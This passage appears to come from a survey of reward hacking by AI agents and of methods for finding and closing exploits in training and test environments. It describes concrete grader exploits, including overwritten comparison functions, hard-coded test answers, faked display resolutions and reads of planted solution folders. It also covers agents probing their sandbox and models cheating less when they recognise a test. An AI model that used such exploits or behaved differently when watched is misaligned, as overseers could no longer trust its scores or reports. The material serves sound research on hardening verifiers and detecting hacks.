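Some hacks leave less visible evidence than others. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, includes one task with no real signal to learn. The AI judges agreed on 41 hacks in that task, and the evidence for all of them was in the agent's course of action, not directly in its code. Even high agreement between AI judges doesn't prove they are right, since they may make the same mistakes.

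In Thaman's manual audit of 100 runs, the automatic rules were correct on 47 of the 50 runs they flagged (94%). In the three false alarms, the agent had listed a directory but had not used the grader's data in it. The audit found no missed exploits, but 50 unflagged runs are too few to rule out a miss rate of nearly 6%. The measured exploit rate before hardening was 6.5%, so the true rate could be almost double that. Thaman acknowledges that checking old runs cannot show how often the rules will miss new kinds of exploit.

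Some disagreements are about what the designer wanted. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives the example of an agent that "fixes" the tests for an ambiguous problem so that they accept every correct answer, which may be helpful. Another agent deletes the tests after they have run. A causal diagram is enough to classify the second case, because the deletion comes too late to affect the score. It isn't enough for the first, because the agent did change the grader but the designer might approve.

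No study appears to have measured whether independent raters agree about what a designer anticipated. In a fair test, each rater would get the same dated design notes and code, and would draw the designer's diagram at an agreed level of detail before learning what the agent did. Raters would probably agree less about this than about whether a hack occurred, because a designer's assumptions leave much less evidence than an agent's commands. For now, the four verdicts have less evidence of reliability than the behaviour labels.

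## Finding routes before and during training

The cases so far were judged after someone had found the exploit. To find routes earlier, a designer can draw a causal diagram and apply the directed-path rule. The rule can't show that an agent will use a path, but it can rule out an incentive if the diagram is complete. If a variable or link is missing, that conclusion may be wrong.

Redrawing the diagram more carefully may not help, since the same person will probably leave out the same arrow. The best remedy is to start from what the agent can do instead of what it is likely to do. The designer lists everything the agent can read, write and contact, and puts each item in the diagram before anyone has thought of how the agent might use it.

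### The agent's powers

Zarov and colleagues built Avalon-M1's defences this way. Their threat model assumes that an agent will use any capability its environment exposes. The agents in a team share a command shell with administrator rights inside a sandbox. The sandbox is run by gVisor, a program that separates it from the machine's own operating system. The shell can change who owns a file, override file permissions and act as another user, but it can't trace other programs or set the clock.

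With these powers an agent can rewrite almost any file, including the program that runs its commands. The team therefore trusts nothing inside the sandbox, only gVisor's kernel, the grading server, and outside services such as the network proxy. In a causal diagram, this means drawing an arrow from the agent's decision to every file in the sandbox and deleting an arrow only when something outside the sandbox blocks it. If the designer forgets a safeguard, an extra arrow stays in the diagram where they can see it, whereas forgetting an arrow in a diagram that starts empty makes the environment look safer than it is.

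The designer should also write down the assumptions under which a high reward means good work, because each one can then be tested. Everitt and colleagues' conditions on the reward function are a general version of such a list. For Avalon-M1's environments, it might include these:

| Assumption | What depends on it | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't set the clock | the outside server spots a replaced file by the time it last changed | try to change the time from the agent's shell |
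| Rust submissions contain no "unsafe" code | such code could start another program without the other checks noticing | submit a program that tries to |
| No connection from the setup phase stays open for the agent | setup may need websites that the agent must not reach | open a connection during setup and try to use it afterwards |

Listing an agent's powers exposes missing links better than it exposes misjudged routes. The boat in CoastRunners used only the controls it was supposed to use, so a list of its powers would not have revealed the hack. The method also works better for software than for hardware, because an operating system defines what a program can access, while nobody could have listed every signal that reached the evolved radio's circuit board.

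Even in software, the list can have gaps. In 25 of Avalon-M1's environments, agents probed the platform instead of the task. For example, some tried to kill the program that runs their commands, which only ended their own sessions. Zarov and colleagues also found that agents could see the names of internal services in environment variables, which are settings that programs in the sandbox can read. A list of only files and web addresses would have missed those names, though the researchers found no case in which an agent obtained credentials.

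### Agents told to find exploits

A designer can also have an agent search for routes by trial. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi's hack agent attacked the company's coding environments before training. It started from exploits seen in early experiments, such as recovering a solution from a cache or from a preinstalled copy of the project, and also looked for new ones. It found many that had not appeared in training and that the team's clean-up did not cover. The team closed these, ran the agent again and found more, and repeated the process until the agent could not exploit any of the environments.

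Xiaomi's team also looked for weak tests without asking an agent to cheat. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then works out what a correct solution requires and compares its judgement of each submission with the reward. If a submission passed but looks wrong, the tests probably have a gap, and if it failed but looks right, they are probably too strict. This can reveal a gap before anyone knows how to exploit it, but only if one of the four attempts happens to pass because of it.

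When a hack agent stops finding exploits, the environment may have none left, or the agent may not be capable enough to find the rest reliably. If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding a particular exploit, the chance that 20 independent attempts all miss it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Training involves far more attempts. Each step of MiMo-V2.6's training used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. If only one attempt in 10,000 found an exploit, an average step would still contain two or three such attempts for training to reinforce.

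Training on known exploits may also do only a limited amount to help models find new kinds. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Stronger models would presumably find more, but the agent in training may be stronger too.

Running two separate searches gives some idea of what both have missed. If one finds $n_1$ exploits, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, a standard estimate from ecology puts the total at

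$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one search finds 20 exploits and another finds 15, with 10 in common (invented figures), the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the searches found 25 different exploits, so about 5 remain to be found. The estimate assumes that each search misses exploits independently of the other. Two agents based on the same model will tend to miss the same ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

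### Forty thousand attempts on public tasks

Bercovich and colleagues searched tasks that others had published. While reviewing one benchmark of command-line tasks, they noticed that an agent could get past more than 15% of the benchmark's verifiers, the programs that check the result. They then took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added an instruction to each prompt to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended.

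This produced over 40,000 attempts, which an AI judge sorted into serious exploits, minor hacks, honest solutions and failures. 395 tasks had at least one hack. Bercovich and colleagues confirmed 331 of these as exploitable, about 18% of the original set, after more attacks, automatic classification and some checks by hand.

Some models often solved the task honestly even when told to cheat. In the final round, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,119 hacks and 1,027 honest solutions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 1,495 hacks and 38 honest solutions. A search can therefore miss an exploit because the attacking model solved the task honestly, so it is sensible to use several models.

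*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher count of 409 exploitable environments among 1,860 tasks, based on the same number of hacks, 3,632. Several of these researchers also worked on that search. The two counts nearly agree on the largest source, a collection called SETA (241 and 238), but differ on the Terminal-Bench family of benchmarks, where the earlier count is 90 and the later one 171. Different rules for confirming tasks or merging duplicates may explain this. The overall share of exploitable tasks is therefore uncertain, but it is about a fifth on either count.

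Both counts are probably too low, because the attackers could not read the verifiers' code. Some tasks could be hacked in several independent ways. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process that looked like the display server, or by replacing the command that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected ones. Fixing one of these routes could leave the others open.

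### Attacking each repair

Zeng and colleagues therefore attack the verifier again after every repair. They first move it into a separate sandbox and copy in only the agent's output files. A "hacker" model that can read the verifier's code then looks for an exploit, and a "fixer" model writes a patch. They keep the patch only if a reviewer finds that it leaves the task unchanged, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task.

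Both the hacker and the fixer were GPT-5.6 Luna, a fairly weak model, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Zeng and colleagues then tested the repaired tasks with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5:

| State of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Successful hacks, verifier's code hidden | Successful hacks, verifier's code shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
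| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

A weaker model can evidently protect an environment against a stronger one to some extent. But when Opus 5 could read the verifier, it still succeeded in most attempts after 15 rounds. Progress had also slowed, with the last five rounds reducing its success rate by only about 4 percentage points.

In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the hacker disabled a comparison function that the tests imported from another library. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, and the hacker overwrote that too. The fixer then built the comparisons directly into the tests. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended them early, and the fixer made another repair after each one.

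Zeng and colleagues compared their loop with a single repair made after collecting up to 15 exploits. They cite a success rate for Opus 5 of 72.5% against the single repair and 63.1% against the loop. But the 72.5% comes from a version of the single repair without the acceptance checks, which passed only 83.0% of honest attempts. With the checks, Opus 5's success rate was 83.3%, so the benefit of repeated attacks is larger than their main comparison suggests.

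The checks matter because a fixer can stop exploits by rejecting good work. When Zeng and colleagues removed all the checks from the loop, Opus 5's hacking rate fell slightly further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

### Predicting when hacking will start

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, assume that some loopholes will remain open and try to predict when a model in training will begin to rely on them. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are hacks. Their simulator gives each training problem three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of simulated attempts and updates the probabilities:

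$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

$S_t$ contains the probabilities for every problem, and $B_t$ contains the outcomes of the simulated attempts. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The term $\beta$ adds new tendencies, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would start hacking under eight new training set-ups. It predicted the median onset with an error of 11.3% and ranked the set-ups fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85. Predictions based on five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, presumably because the onset varies so much by chance.

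A model that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach the onset earlier. More attempts at each problem could bring the onset forward, because training can reinforce only hacks that occur in those attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 is a hack, a group of 16 attempts contains a hack 1.6% of the time and a group of 64 contains one 6.2% of the time. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that honest successes may then be scarce when the hard problems arrive. The four orders they chose using the simulator delayed the onset in real training by 96.6% on average, compared with four baseline orders.

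These experiments covered only two loopholes. A model could replace the function that ran its tests, or hard-code the answers to example tests it could see. Deng and colleagues had a detector for each, and the simulator learns from what the detectors record. If a model exploited something the detectors did not recognise, the simulator would count it as a correct answer or a failure, so the method can't reveal a new route, though it can help a designer postpone the use of a known one.

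### Auditing attempts during training

Training itself is the most extensive search for exploits, and its records can show what the agent found. Zarov and colleagues audited Avalon-M1's 147 environments every one to three days, covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each time. They used four kinds of check:

- **invariants:** events that should never happen, such as a session with two final results or a reward that isn't a finite number
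- **health rates:** the share of sessions lost to crashes and other faults
- **signatures:** traces of known cheating, such as reading the grader's folders or fetching files from a code-hosting site
- **scores:** large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and the three best sessions in each environment, whose submissions the team rebuilt and examined

Unusual scores can reveal routes that nobody has thought of, which signatures can't catch. The always-failing WebAssembly interpreter and the lookup-table compiler both had unusual scores.

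High scores are less useful for finding hacks when honest solutions can easily reach the maximum. When METR inspected o3's highest-scoring runs on RE-Bench, it found hacks in three families of tasks. It then read every run in those families and found many more, because many attempts at cheating had failed and not scored well. On HCAST, where no score can exceed 1, a successful hack can get the same score as a good solution, so METR asked another model to read the runs. Checking high scores and using a model to read runs both raised many false alarms.

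During training, Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. Many were unrelated to cheating. Faults that killed sessions affected 49 environments, and wrong grading or broken tasks affected 34. The team treats these as reward problems too, because an environment that returns zero after a fault trains the agent to avoid whatever it was doing. For example, if careful solutions take longer to run and so time out more often, false zeros will teach the agent to be less careful.

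The team found many kinds of fault in agents' attempts before it found them in code review. Its audits of the environments before training had missed these faults. This is good evidence that review isn't enough, but it doesn't show how much review catches, because the 305 fixes exclude repairs made before training. Some faults are also hard to see by reading code. For example, the sandbox in the Redis task would have looked sound to a reviewer who didn't know that it failed under administrator rights.

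These audits can miss rare exploits. If the sessions were spread evenly, each round would cover about 70 to 700 sessions per environment. A route used in 1% of an environment's sessions would turn up about once in a small round and seven times in a large one. By then, training may already have reinforced it, and a model that has learned an exploit can return to it quickly, as Beigi and colleagues' model did.

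Logs from tests are worth checking as carefully as logs from training, because AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

### Instructions against unforeseen routes

A designer who can't find every route could simply tell the agent not to use any. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested this with 89 command-line tasks. They put a folder named `admin/` in the agent's workspace, containing the reference solution and the tests, and installed a monitor that recorded any access to those files. The method comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which introduced it for text-based games and makes an AI judge unnecessary. Five models attempted the tasks with no warning and with four increasingly specific instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol responded as one would hope:

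| Instruction added to the prompt | Attempts that accessed the files |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| There may be a vulnerability; avoid it | 15.9% |
| There may be an information leak; avoid it | 5.7% |
| Do not access files with the solution or tests | 0% |
| Don't read the content of `admin/` | 0% |

The vaguest warning is the most realistic, because a designer can't name a route that nobody has noticed. It reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by about half and GLM-5.2's from 44.9% to 25.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%, but each condition had fewer than 90 attempts, so the increase could be due to chance. Gemini still read the folder in 16.3% of attempts when told not to.

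These rates may overstate how well a vague warning works against unforeseen routes. The planted folder came with a file that described its contents as solutions and tests, so a warned agent could easily recognise the folder as what to avoid. A real flaw in a grader has no such label. Roth and colleagues also call their rates a lower bound on all hacking, because the monitor misses cheating that doesn't involve the folder.

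The no-warning rate includes behaviour that some users would accept. The explanatory file described the folder's contents but did not forbid reading them. In one such attempt, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full reference solution, told the user about it and offered to redo the work without it.

Specific instructions can also leave room for closely related actions. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the content of `admin/`. After running the scripts there, it reasoned that running them might still be allowed.

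An instruction may fail even when it names the route. *BAITBENCH* gave seven agents data-modelling tasks in which the shortcut lay in the data. In one task, each row belonged to an entity, such as a particular device, and the number to predict was

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

The features $x$ help predict $y$, but the offset $b_e$ is specific to entity $e$ and unrelated to the features. The same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could estimate each offset by averaging that entity's training values. This improved the public score but did not help on a hidden test with new entities. In a second task, the training data included planted near-copies of the test rows, and a third task had no real pattern to find.

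AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. A rule warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities, included in half the runs, reduced the rate by only 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, but four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made almost no difference, with rates of 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it.

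An agent can obey a ban on reading a folder by leaving the folder alone, but to avoid exploiting overlapping entities, it has to recognise the problem in its own model and give up a method that raises the score it was told to maximise. The judges' broad definition also included ordinary optimisation that ended up fitting the flaw, so some of the 57.1% may not have been deliberate. Even so, six of the seven agents usually showed in their hacked runs that they had noticed the shortcut or had doubts about the method.

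The hidden test was much better at identifying hacked runs than the instructions were at preventing them. On the prediction tasks scored by error, the median gap between the public and hidden scores was 1.005 for hacked runs and 0.012 for the others. The difference is partly explained by the judges having seen the hidden scores. The test worked because the researchers knew about the shortcut and removed it from the hidden data. A designer who hadn't noticed the overlapping entities would probably have set aside rows at random, leaving the same entities in both tests.

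### The December 2026 cheating rates

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than others. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) was one of the technology press articles on the story. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1. It measures reward hacking in 20 models as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

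The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). Most of the rates below come from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), but the figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker itself.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
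|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. The lowest rates are less precise than they look. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8%. The test also counts some behaviour that is only loosely reward hacking. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

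A low rate shows that a model seldom uses the shortcuts in the test, not that other environments have no shortcuts. For a given route, the chance that an agent hacks through it is

$$P(\text{hack}) = o \times f \times u,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the route is open and 0 if it is closed, $f$ is the chance that the agent finds an open route, and $u$ is the chance that it uses a route it has found. The test's designers left their shortcuts open, so $o = 1$ and the rate measures $f \times u$. It provides no information about $o$ for any other route.

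Newer models may also be better at finding routes. Suppose an older model uses 60% of the exploits it finds and a newer one uses only 5% (all figures are invented). If a test plants an obvious shortcut that both always find, they exploit it in 60% and 5% of runs. If the older model finds an obscure flaw in 1% of runs and the newer one finds it in 20%, they exploit it in 0.6% and 1% of runs. The newer model looks much more honest on the test but cheats slightly more often on the obscure flaw.

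Some models may also behave better because they recognise the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of "honeypots", environments with planted shortcuts. It almost never cheated in most of them and cheated about 10% of the time overall, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it cheated on a Terminal-Bench task whose flaws nobody had planted, and seemed to exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 did.

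In one honeypot where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the large drop comes from a single environment. The result is a reason to be cautious about low cheating rates on planted shortcuts in general, though it does not show that Fable 5.2 recognised Gray Swan's scenarios.

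Even without recognition, results from one kind of shortcut transfer poorly to another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. All four cheated on at least 78% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench and on at most 2% of the tasks in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 accessed the planted folder more often than the other three but cheated the least on ImpossibleBench.

A model that uses fewer of the exploits it finds will still probably do less damage in an environment with undiscovered flaws, so developers should try to lower the share it uses. But they can't use that share to decide whether a particular grader is sound. Zeng and colleagues repaired 53 tasks from KernelBench, in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors. Without access to the verifier's code, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 93.1% of its attempts to hack these tasks before the repairs and in none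 afterwards. When it could see the repaired verifiers' code, it succeeded in 81.1% of its attempts.
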